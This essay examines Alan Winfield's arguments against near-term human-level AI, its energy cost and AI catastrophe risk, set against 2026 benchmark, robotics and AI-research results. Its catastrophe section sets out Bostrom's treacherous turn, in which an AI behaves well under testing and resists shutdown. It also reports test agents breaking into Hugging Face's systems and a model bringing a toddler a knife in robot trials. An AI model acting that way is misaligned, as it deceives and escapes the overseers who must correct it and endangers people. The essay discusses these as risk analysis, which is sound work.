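# Alan Winfield's skepticism about superintelligence, the singularity and AI extinction risk

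## February 2014: why Winfield said robots would not match humans by 2029

Alan Winfield is a British roboticist and Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England in Bristol. Since 2014 he has argued in blog posts, papers and interviews that machines with human-level intelligence are a long way off, that an AI catastrophe is improbable, and that fear of one draws attention from the harm AI already does. He had doubts before then, and *The Rights of Robot* (Winfield, 2007) refers back to a 2006 post on "wild predictions of human level AI".

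Winfield's background is in engineering. According to UWE Bristol, he earned a doctorate in digital communications at the University of Hull in 1984, then co-founded and ran the company APD Communications until he joined UWE in 1992. He co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory there. He wrote *Robotics: A Very Short Introduction* (2012) and chaired the group that drafted IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

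Narrow AI is good at one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating. Winfield usually uses the term "human-equivalent AI" for a machine with the general competence of a human adult, which he treats as the same thing as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an August 2014 article for *The Observer*, he wrote that such a machine would have to learn, most likely over some years, and apply what it learned to new situations, as a toddler finds that wooden blocks can be stacked, make a noise and serve as a step to a bookshelf. He said it would also have to understand meaning and context and, in all likelihood, be self-aware.

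A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds across most fields. The British statistician I. J. Good described a route to it in 1965, in a passage that Wood (2008) quotes in *Anticipating the singularity*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. This would start a chain reaction, which he called an "intelligence explosion". The singularity is the supposed point at which AI passes human intelligence, improves itself rapidly and makes the human future unpredictable.

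### Kurzweil's date

Winfield was answering Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whom Google had appointed director of engineering at the end of 2012. In February 2014 Kurzweil gave an interview to *The Observer*, which other papers also covered. The Independent's *Robots will be smarter than us all by 2029* reported his view that by then computers would understand language, learn from experience and outsmart even the most intelligent people. Kurzweil thought this put him at about the median of expert opinion. In 1990 he had correctly predicted that a computer would beat a chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

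Kurzweil had already bet on the date, against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, define his prediction more precisely than any headline. Three judges exchange typed messages with one computer and three people, for two hours with each, so the computer doesn't need a body to win. It passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and if the judges' median ranking places it as at least as human as two of the three people.

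### The five reasons

Winfield (2014) replied in a blog post on 28 February. He wrote that he respected Kurzweil as an inventor but thought him "profoundly wrong", and suspected that Kurzweil wanted to live long enough to see his prediction come true. He gave five reasons for disagreeing.

- Intelligence is not one thing that humans or animals have more or less of. People have an analytical kind, which IQ tests reward, an emotional kind, which matters "oddly" for making decisions, and a social kind, with which they guess what others believe and feel. So it is unclear what "as smart as humans" means.
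- Human intelligence comes with a body. Winfield took from the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard the view that engineers have to design body and mind together, and he added that no existing method of engineering shows them how.
- The human whom a robot must match is presumably an adult, and a well-educated one. Between birth and adulthood come development, much of which "somehow happens automatically", and a great deal of nurture. Researchers had only begun to study how a robot might grow up.
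- Computing power is not a design. To count on Moore's law, the regular doubling of what fits on a chip, is in Winfield's comparison like thinking that a cathedral takes only a lot of marble. The builders also need a plan, or the know-how to realise one.
- People learn, generalise from what they learn and apply it to completely different problems. No machine could do this. (Winfield conceded that a robot as smart as a human need not be conscious.)

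He concluded from these that engineers would need whole new theories, including theories of intelligence and of development, before they could start. Even if somebody had already built a robot with the right potential, it might not have time to develop by 2029. He knew of no very large research project working on all these problems together. One candidate, Robot Companions, had been shortlisted for ten years of European Union funding but lost. He did not consider companies in this assessment. Six days earlier he had dismissed Google's purchase of the British firm DeepMind as "large AI Company buys small AI Company". Google DeepMind now makes the Gemini models, which are among the most capable in the world.

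Winfield later extended the forecast in his 2019 essay *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*. He repeated the five reasons almost word for word but denied that robots would be smarter than humans by "2029, 2039 or 2049". In the same passage he cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer put a 50% chance on human-level AI during the 2040s. He added little to support the two later dates except an estimate of the energy that evolving such a machine would take. This is a weakness, because the five reasons list things that engineers did not know without indicating how long they would take to find out. The passage still ends with his confidence about the next "15 years" and his worry about the time left before 2029. In 2017 he had gone further. euRobotics' *Robots not smarter than humans for centuries says robot expert Alan Winfield* reports him saying that the wait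 could last hundreds of years and comparing the difficulty to that of faster-than-light travel.

### Mathematics without a body or a childhood

Winfield's prediction has fared worst in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the record on that tier at 38%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on a revised version of the tier for the general-purpose model that the company released in September 2026. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. This access does not seem to have helped the earlier record-holder, also an OpenAI model, which did better on the problems that Epoch had held back (55%) than on those OpenAI could see (25%).

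Open problems have no answer key. For more than a decade mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 246 of each other. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes Alpöge's proof of the generalized form, written in a language that lets a computer check every step, among its examples of recent progress.

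Scores outside mathematics are lower, but still high for a machine without an upbringing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, OpenAI lists 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for its own GPT-6 Astra, both with tools.

None of these systems has a body or spent years growing up. Winfield had written of intelligence and embodiment that "you can't have one without the other", which is wrong for work of this kind. A defender could answer that the models depend on both indirectly, since they learn from text by people who had bodies and childhoods. That may well be why the method works, but it doesn't support the forecast, because if a machine can learn the results of human upbringing from text, its makers need not repeat the upbringing. They can also copy a trained model in moments, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

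Winfield's cathedral comparison holds up better as a point about computing than as a reason to expect delay. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research on training methods, so computing power, the marble in his comparison, was indeed not enough by itself. But Winfield thought the missing design would have to rest on a theory. In a blog post on the 2019 essay, he compared pursuing human-equivalent AI without a mathematical theory of intelligence to building particle accelerators without the Standard Model of physics, and he expected such "ad-hoc" work to yield advances in narrow AI. There is still no such theory, yet ad hoc work has produced machines that prove famous conjectures and answer questions in dozens of other fields. His own example suggests that a theory may not be necessary, since medieval masons built cathedrals using rules of thumb and long practice, centuries before anyone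 had a theory of structures.

### Learning something new

Winfield's main reason was general learning, and the ARC-AGI-3 test comes close to what he described. It puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human player.

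These are small settings with clear rules, and a model that masters them can still fail when the wording of a problem changes. In about 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had altered. So general learning is no longer "unsolved", as Winfield called it in 2014, but it is less consistent in machines than in people.

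The main finding from their benchmark is that the models' performance is patchy. Its 544 questions are easy for people (for example, how many of these mugs have no steam rising from them?), but at least one model got each question wrong while the researchers were writing them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the strict score counts a family as solved only if a model answers every variant correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in all. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

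About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning does little to prevent these errors. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. People showed the opposite profile, doing best on pictures and worst on arithmetic and logic. These results seem to support Winfield's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity. But that claim is a weak reason to expect delay, since a machine with an uneven profile can surpass people in one field after another while still making basic visual errors.

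The consistency results are also weaker evidence of human superiority than they seem. The human volunteers answered one question from each family and got 90.8% right, even after the researchers had thrown out every question that more than one of four people missed. The volunteers did not have to give sixteen correct answers in a row. A person whose mistakes fell at random at that rate would do so about one time in five.

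### Robots

The same models do much worse when they have to control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and tasks are usually easier in simulation than in the real world.

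Some of the failures seem to closely match what Winfield meant by embodiment. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to grip the handles. All four language models did better than specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at general manipulation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text. When controlling the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios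 to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The results do show that a model with good judgement in text may not act on it safely when controlling a robot.

Winfield was wrong about how robots would improve. He expected progress to wait for a new kind of engineering that designs body and mind together. Instead, engineers have connected models that learned mostly from text and images to whatever robot was at hand. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes GPT-6 Astra painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with very good results after five attempts. Researchers at Anthropic found that earlier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a ready-made controller. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) summarises a robotics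 evaluation company's index, in which language models now hold the first two places, ahead of every system built specially for robots. The company has tracked five benchmarks since January 2025. The share of their tasks on which the best system succeeded at least four times in five rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August 2026, and then to 43% by November.

Even so, most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Robotics has a long record of overly optimistic predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues have collected many of them, including a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. More recently, some predictions have proved too pessimistic. The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoids, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test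 for humanoid robots*, had thought that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would require a sense of touch. Robots did both using only cameras, after people had steered them through each task hundreds of times.

### Two readings of the forecast

Whether Winfield's forecast holds depends on what he meant by matching humans. His title refers to robots, and his reasons involve emotion, social sense and the body, so the natural reading is a robot with the full range of human competence, able both to run a stranger's household and to do the accounts. No such robot exists as of December 2026. The best language model fails about four in ten episodes of a simulated test with ten tasks, and three years is a short time to get from there to everything an adult can do. On this reading he will probably be right about 2029, though the gains of autumn 2026 make that less certain than it was a year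 ago.

The forecast can also be read as being about a machine that outperforms people at most intellectual work. This is closer to what Kurzweil meant, and it fits Winfield's own definition of human-equivalent AI in his 2019 essay, "an AI or a robot, its embodied counterpart". In mathematics such a machine nearly exists. Other desk work is further behind, but OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, up from 18.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With three years left, the forecast read this way is more likely to fail than to hold, and the extension to 2039 and 2049 looks much less likely to hold. For robots, the later forecasts could still prove right or wrong. Winfield gave no separate argument for them, and although the need for a body has held up best of his five reasons, it is also the area where engineers have lately progressed fastest.

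## July 2014: the energy cost of evolving a human-level AI

Several of Winfield's five reasons rest on the lack of a theory from which to design a mind. Artificial evolution might not need such a theory. Engineers start with a population of random robots or programs, test each one, copy the better performers with small changes, and repeat this over many simulated generations, without needing to understand how the winners work. In July 2014 Winfield tried to show that this approach would take far too much energy.

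Winfield was criticizing a suggestion by the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine of at least human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He argues that each would follow the one before within decades, unless something like a war or a ban prevented it. To support the step from AI to AI+, he argues that engineers who had evolved an AI could improve the evolutionary algorithm, keep it running and get AI+.

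Chalmers was more cautious than Kurzweil. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. He favoured simulated evolution as the way to build it. *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk he gave that year, lists his verdicts on four methods: direct programming was "really hard", brain emulation "not extendible", learning "still hard", and simulated evolution "where my money is". Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) describes the same preference.

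### Two bounds on natural evolution

*Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, a four-page conference paper by Winfield, begins with natural evolution, the only process that has produced human intelligence. Winfield expressed the energy it used in exajoules (EJ). An exajoule is 10^18 joules, and humanity used about 539 EJ in 2010.

His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has ever captured. He took 3,000 EJ a year for the 390 million years since plants spread over the land, and 1,500 EJ a year for the 3 billion years before that, when nearly all life was in the sea. The sum is about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ. That energy supported every organism that has ever lived, so human evolution cannot have used more.

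He estimated a lower bound of about 8,000 EJ by counting only the direct ancestors of humans, in seven stages. For each stage, he multiplied the energy that one individual uses before it reproduces by the population size and the number of generations. He admitted that the population sizes were little more than guesses. He called the result a lower bound because it left out plants and insects, which human ancestors depended on for food.

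That total is ten times too high. Winfield's printed figure at every stage is ten times what his own inputs give, probably because he made a mistake converting kilojoules to exajoules.

| Stage | Energy per individual (kJ) | Generations | Population | Printed total (EJ) | Recalculated (EJ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hominid | 46,537,500 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primate | 7,300,000 | 4 million | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
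| Mammal | 73,000 | 750 million | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrate | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrate | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organism | 3,650 | 100 million | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organism | 0.0001 | 1.1 trillion | 100 million | 109 | 11 |
| Sum | | | | 7,887 | 789 |

The corrected lower bound is about a year and a half of human energy use at the 2010 rate, instead of fifteen years. The correction changes little, because the two bounds were already a factor of 700 million apart (now seven billion) and Winfield used neither to calculate his main result. The bounds are so far apart because he did not know how much of the rest of life on Earth had to evolve before humans could. Species constantly reshape the conditions in which other species live, and he thought it almost certainly impossible to disentangle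 them. He concluded that engineers would have to evolve whole artificial ecosystems, which nobody knew how to keep going for long enough.

### From a worm to 200 years

Winfield used the formula E = gpe to calculate the energy cost of artificial evolution. The total energy E is the number of generations g, times the population size p, times the energy e needed to simulate and test one creature.

Winfield started from the state of evolutionary robotics, where the most complex robot controllers evolved so far contained perhaps 100 artificial neurons. That is the same order of magnitude as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons connected by about 5,000 synapses. Evolving such a controller might take a population of 100 over 1,000 generations. A workstation could do it in ten hours, using about 9,000 kJ.

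A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Winfield therefore estimated that e would be 10^10 to 10^12 times greater for a creature of human complexity than for one at the level of the worm. The estimate assumes that a human-equivalent AI needs a network about as complex as the brain, which he called "almost certainly not a safe assumption".

He also had to guess how the energy needed grows with complexity. He modeled this on Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's energy use to its mass and gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope for animals is below 1, so a large animal uses less energy per kilogram than a small one. Winfield expected a slope above 1 for simulated creatures, because more complex ones would also need longer tests. He had some evidence that the energy needed rises quickly. Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard had used 100 CPU-years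 on a supercomputing cluster to evolve virtual creatures whose only skill was crossing ridged ice.

In a blog post of 19 July, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution*, Winfield (2014) estimated that simulating and testing one creature of human complexity would take 10^14 kJ, or 0.1 EJ. He multiplied this by 1,000,000 to account for the population, the generations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the many runs that would fail. The result is 100,000 EJ, or 186 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate, which he rounded to 200 years. Robohub republished the post on 28 July as *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014).

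The multiplication is correct, but the 0.1 EJ looks like the wrong quantity. Neither the paper nor the post derives it. It is about 10^10 times 9,000 kJ, the energy used by a whole evolutionary run of 100,000 tests. One test uses 90 joules. The paper's sketch of how e might rise with the number of neurons also suggests that the 0.1 EJ is for a whole run, since its energy axis begins at 1,000 kJ, far above 90 joules. If this reconstruction is right, Winfield counted the population and the generations twice, once in the 0.1 EJ and again in the million.

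If the calculation starts from 90 joules and everything else stays the same, the total falls from 100,000 EJ to 0.9 EJ. Humanity used that much energy in about 15 hours in 2010. With the higher of his two scaling factors, 10^12, the total is 90 EJ, or two months of energy use at the 2010 rate.

The 200-year figure should therefore be dropped, but evolving a mind could still take a great deal of energy. In the comments under the post, Winfield remarked that supercomputers draw megawatts, and that using an exajoule at one megawatt takes some 32,000 years. Even a data centre drawing a gigawatt would need 32 years. He also called his factor of a million very optimistic, and his own table supports that. It implies about 20 trillion ancestors since the first multi-celled animals, 20 million times as many creatures as he allowed for.

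The length of the tests could matter even more. A simple robot controller can be tested in a short trial, but Winfield thought a human-equivalent AI would need years to develop. If each test lasted twenty simulated years instead of one minute, the energy needed would rise about ten-million-fold, to far more than 100,000 EJ.

Better hardware, by contrast, lowers the energy cost. *Energy requirements of the singularity*, a blog essay on the same question by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, gives a doubling time of 1.57 years for computations per joule. Had that rate held from 2014 to 2026, the same computation would now take about a two-hundredth of the energy. Sandberg gave no total because he thought the energy needs of an intelligence explosion were unclear. They would be modest if it depended on clever insights and large if it took a huge computing project. That seems a better conclusion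 than Winfield's, because the inputs are so uncertain that the same formula can yield hours or thousands of years of human energy use.

### The Go match

Winfield also compared the energy used by each side in the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In his 2019 essay he wrote that Lee burned about 170 kcal in a two-hour game, the energy in an egg sandwich, and that AlphaGo used around 50,000 times more. In a June 2019 talk he added that Lee's consumption was about 1 watt, like an LED night light, and that AlphaGo's matched the output of a 50 kW generator. He gave the same figures in a June 2025 talk.

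The conversion is wrong by a factor of about 100. The 170 kcal equal about 711,000 joules, or an average of 99 watts over two hours. A 50 kW machine would have used roughly 500 times as much power as Lee.

The ratio of 50,000 may come from Mattheij's blog post *Another Way Of Looking At Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*. Mattheij estimated that the machine used 1 megawatt and Lee's brain alone used 20 watts, which gives that ratio. (His own inputs, 2,200 processors at 200 watts each, come to only 0.44 megawatts.) If Winfield took the ratio from there, directly or at second hand, he applied it to the energy use of a whole body, though it was based on the brain alone, and the 50 kW is 50,000 times his mistaken figure of 1 watt.

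DeepMind's own figure is lower still, at about 10,000 watts for the version that beat Lee, which ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips. This is about 100 times the power of Lee's body, or 500 times that of his brain. The figure, from a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), is a rating for the chips and excludes the energy used for training. Winfield noted that his own figure excluded it too.

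The essay used the match to illustrate a conjecture that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. But AlphaGo played Go by its own method rather than by simulating Lee, and engineers can make such methods more efficient. By October 2017 AlphaGo Zero ran on four chips and had won 100 games to 0 against the version that defeated Lee. Chess programs gained even more efficiency. Mattheij points out that by 2009 one running on a mobile phone could match Deep Blue, the machine that had beaten Kasparov.

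### What training costs

Engineers train today's leading models by gradient descent, not simulated evolution. A computer measures the error in a model's output, calculates how a small change to each of the model's numerical weights would affect that error, adjusts all the weights to reduce it, and repeats this with new examples. Each test in simulated evolution provides much less information, because a creature receives a score for its whole performance, with no indication of which connections to change.

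*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two stages of training at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. This second stage is closer to evolution because the model tries things and gets a score, but engineers use the scores to adjust one model's weights instead of breeding a population.

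Winfield had listed three ways to make a human-equivalent AI: design it, reverse-engineer it or evolve it. Training fits none of them well. It has the advantage he saw in evolution, that nobody has to understand how the resulting intelligence works, but it doesn't require the amount of energy he calculated for evolution.

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use to train their models. In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The count includes the stages after pretraining, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10^26 operations.

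Anthropic gave no figure for energy, but an estimate is possible. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 700 watts. If it achieves 40% of that speed in practice, and servers and cooling double the power, 10^26 operations take about 100 gigawatt-hours, or 0.00035 EJ. Outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are of the same order, at 52 to 62 gigawatt-hours.

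In 2010, humanity used 0.00035 EJ about every 20 seconds. Winfield's 100,000 EJ is nearly 300 million times more, and even the corrected 0.9 EJ would be enough for some 2,500 such training runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because his million allowed for failed attempts and a single training run doesn't. But if a company used a hundred times as much energy on experiments as on the final run, his figure would still be about three million times higher. The models also learn from text that people wrote, so part of what they know depended on energy already used in natural evolution.

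None of this contradicts the 2014 paper, which was about evolution and may well be right that evolving a mind from scratch is impractical. But in a July 2019 post about his essay, Winfield stretched the argument to human-equivalent AI in general, writing that the energy required was "likely to limit progress" towards it. By then AlphaGo, his own example, had shown that training could produce superhuman Go play without an evolved brain.

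Energy could still become a limit, since companies keep building larger data centres and running the finished models takes power too. But McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on them, even if training runs do not grow much. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software, not hardware. He was right about that, although the method that worked was learning, which he had rated "still hard", rather than evolution, which he had favoured.

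## August 2014: the argument that an AI catastrophe is improbable

Three weeks after publishing his energy estimate, Winfield considered whether a human-equivalent AI would be dangerous if someone did build one. *The Observer* published his answer on 10 August 2014 under the headline *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster*. On 23 August, Winfield posted his submitted text, with added notes, under the title *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*.

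He described two camps of believers in the singularity. The utopians were "wealthy middle-aged men" who hoped that a benevolent superintelligence would make them immortal. The doomsayers expected one to end civilisation, and had the old stories on their side, from the Golem to *The Matrix*. None of this bears on whether either camp is right. His argument proper is a list of five things that must all happen before AI threatens humanity:

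1. People build a human-equivalent AI.
2. The AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It improves itself until it is superintelligent.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

Winfield concluded that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable". He had explained in February why he doubted the first step, and his notes deal with the next two.

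Winfield argued that an AI with the abilities of an ordinary adult would not understand itself well enough to redesign itself. It would need to know everything that its designers, probably a whole team, knew, and also have insights they had missed. He thought this "surely very unlikely".

Winfield saw no sound reason to expect that even an AI as clever as a very clever cognitive scientist would find it easy to improve itself. He thought it more logical to suppose that each gain in intelligence would be harder than the last, which would act as a brake. In 2014 he concluded that an intelligence explosion was "also very unlikely". His 2019 essay repeats the reasoning nearly word for word but omits that conclusion. Neither version has any argument for the last two steps, although Winfield wrote in both that each of the five steps needs detailed consideration.

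### Multiplying the steps

Winfield gave no probabilities for the five steps. If each has a 50% chance, all of them happen about 3% of the time. At 80% each the figure is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. A catastrophe can never be more likely than its least likely step, so requiring all five does lower the odds. Whether it lowers them to "improbable" depends on how likely each step is, and someone who finds every step very likely should expect the catastrophe.

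The multiplication works only if the chance of each step is its chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, which is easy to overlook. The fifth step, for example, is that people fail to switch off a machine that is already far cleverer than they are and is already gathering resources. Most people asked today would say they could probably switch off a dangerous computer, but that is a different question. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 33%. Giving all five steps a 50% chance would put it at about 3%.

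The result also depends on how many steps the author divides the scenario into. Michael Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* sets out a 1993 argument by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which has two steps to superintelligence: people build computers of at least human intelligence, and those computers rapidly increase their own intelligence. Winfield has three steps because he also includes full self-understanding. If each step has a 50% chance, superintelligence has a 25% chance on Vinge's list and a 12.5% chance on Winfield's, even though the evidence about machines is the same.

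The list also describes only one route to catastrophe. People could deliberately use a powerful AI to do great damage, or thousands of copies of a human-level system could do it without any of them becoming superintelligent. Three independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total risk of about 9%. Real routes are not independent, since most of them require a very capable AI, but a low probability for one route still doesn't show that the whole risk is low.

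Finally, an improbable disaster may deserve a lot of effort if it is bad enough. A 3% chance of killing eight billion people means 240 million expected deaths. This objection needs a defensible probability and some reason to think that the effort would reduce it. Without them, the same calculation can justify alarm about almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. But Winfield could hardly reject the objection outright. He wanted people to worry about bioterrorism, and a bioterrorist attack that threatened civilisation would also need a long series of things to go wrong.

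### Bostrom's case

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the fullest argument on the other side, *Superintelligence* (2014), that same summer. In his view, the fourth and fifth steps both follow from the third unless people have solved some very hard problems beforehand, so they are not separate pieces of bad luck.

Bostrom first claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have decent aims. He adds that a machine can achieve most goals more easily if it stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and controls more resources. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them. Such a machine isn't malicious and hasn't malfunctioned, so Winfield's phrase for the fourth step, "accidentally or maliciously", doesn't cover the case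 that worries Bostrom most.

The same reasoning applies to pulling the plug. A machine that could foresee people shutting it down for bad behaviour would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer do so. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn". Because of it, good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of good behaviour later. People also have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do and accept losing a system they rely on. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI has since been strengthening its monitoring and security. Those agents were far from superintelligent. Winfield gave no argument that people would succeed in switching off something much more capable, though his case needed one.

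His reasoning does answer part of Bostrom's case. Most of what Bostrom says about goals and treachery concerns a machine already far ahead of people, so it isn't evidence that anyone will build one. The treacherous turn is also most dangerous if the machine gains its lead quickly. If progress is slow, people will see weaker systems fail first and can correct the methods before the stakes become so high. Bostrom thought a rapid or moderately rapid rise more likely than one lasting decades, so a good deal of the disagreement depends on Winfield's brake.

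### Does each improvement get harder?

Bostrom expressed the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Winfield's argument that improvement would slow concerns only the difficulty. A more intelligent AI would also be a better researcher, which would increase the quality-weighted effort, so the outcome depends on whether effort or difficulty grows faster.

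Suppose an AI takes 12 months to design its successor. If each generation does research twice as fast as the last, but each improvement is 50% harder, the next design takes 9 months and the one after that just under 7. Until some physical limit intervenes, the intervals keep shrinking, and any number of generations takes less than four years in total. If each generation is only 50% faster and each improvement is twice as hard, the intervals lengthen to 16 months and then 21, and progress keeps slowing. Each improvement is harder than the last in both cases, so Winfield may well be right about the difficulty and still be wrong that it prevents an explosion.

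By 2026 there was evidence against these two steps. Full self-understanding now looks unnecessary. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers mostly harness intelligence from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely pretraining. Human researchers run experiments and keep what works, which lets them improve models they do not fully understand, and an AI can do the same.

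To some extent AI already does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own, speed up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from March to October, the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI still considers people central to the work, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), and some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day using the agents.

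If agents did 46% of a research team's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the team would still need 54% of the time, so it would be less than twice as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. The human share would limit the team's speed until little of it was left, and then the speed would rise quite suddenly.

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.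 If improvements were getting harder and nothing made up for it, the loss would have fallen more slowly.

The cause of the jump is still uncertain. One forum commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary events explain most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of human research at once, with plenty of computing power already available. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), uses a broader index of model capabilities. On that index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused the first speed-up, so the second may also be due to the new method of training reasoning models,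 which Anthropic would have adopted at scale later than OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on every measure. Progress on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, was linear throughout. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on conditions like these. Loss is also an incomplete measure because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

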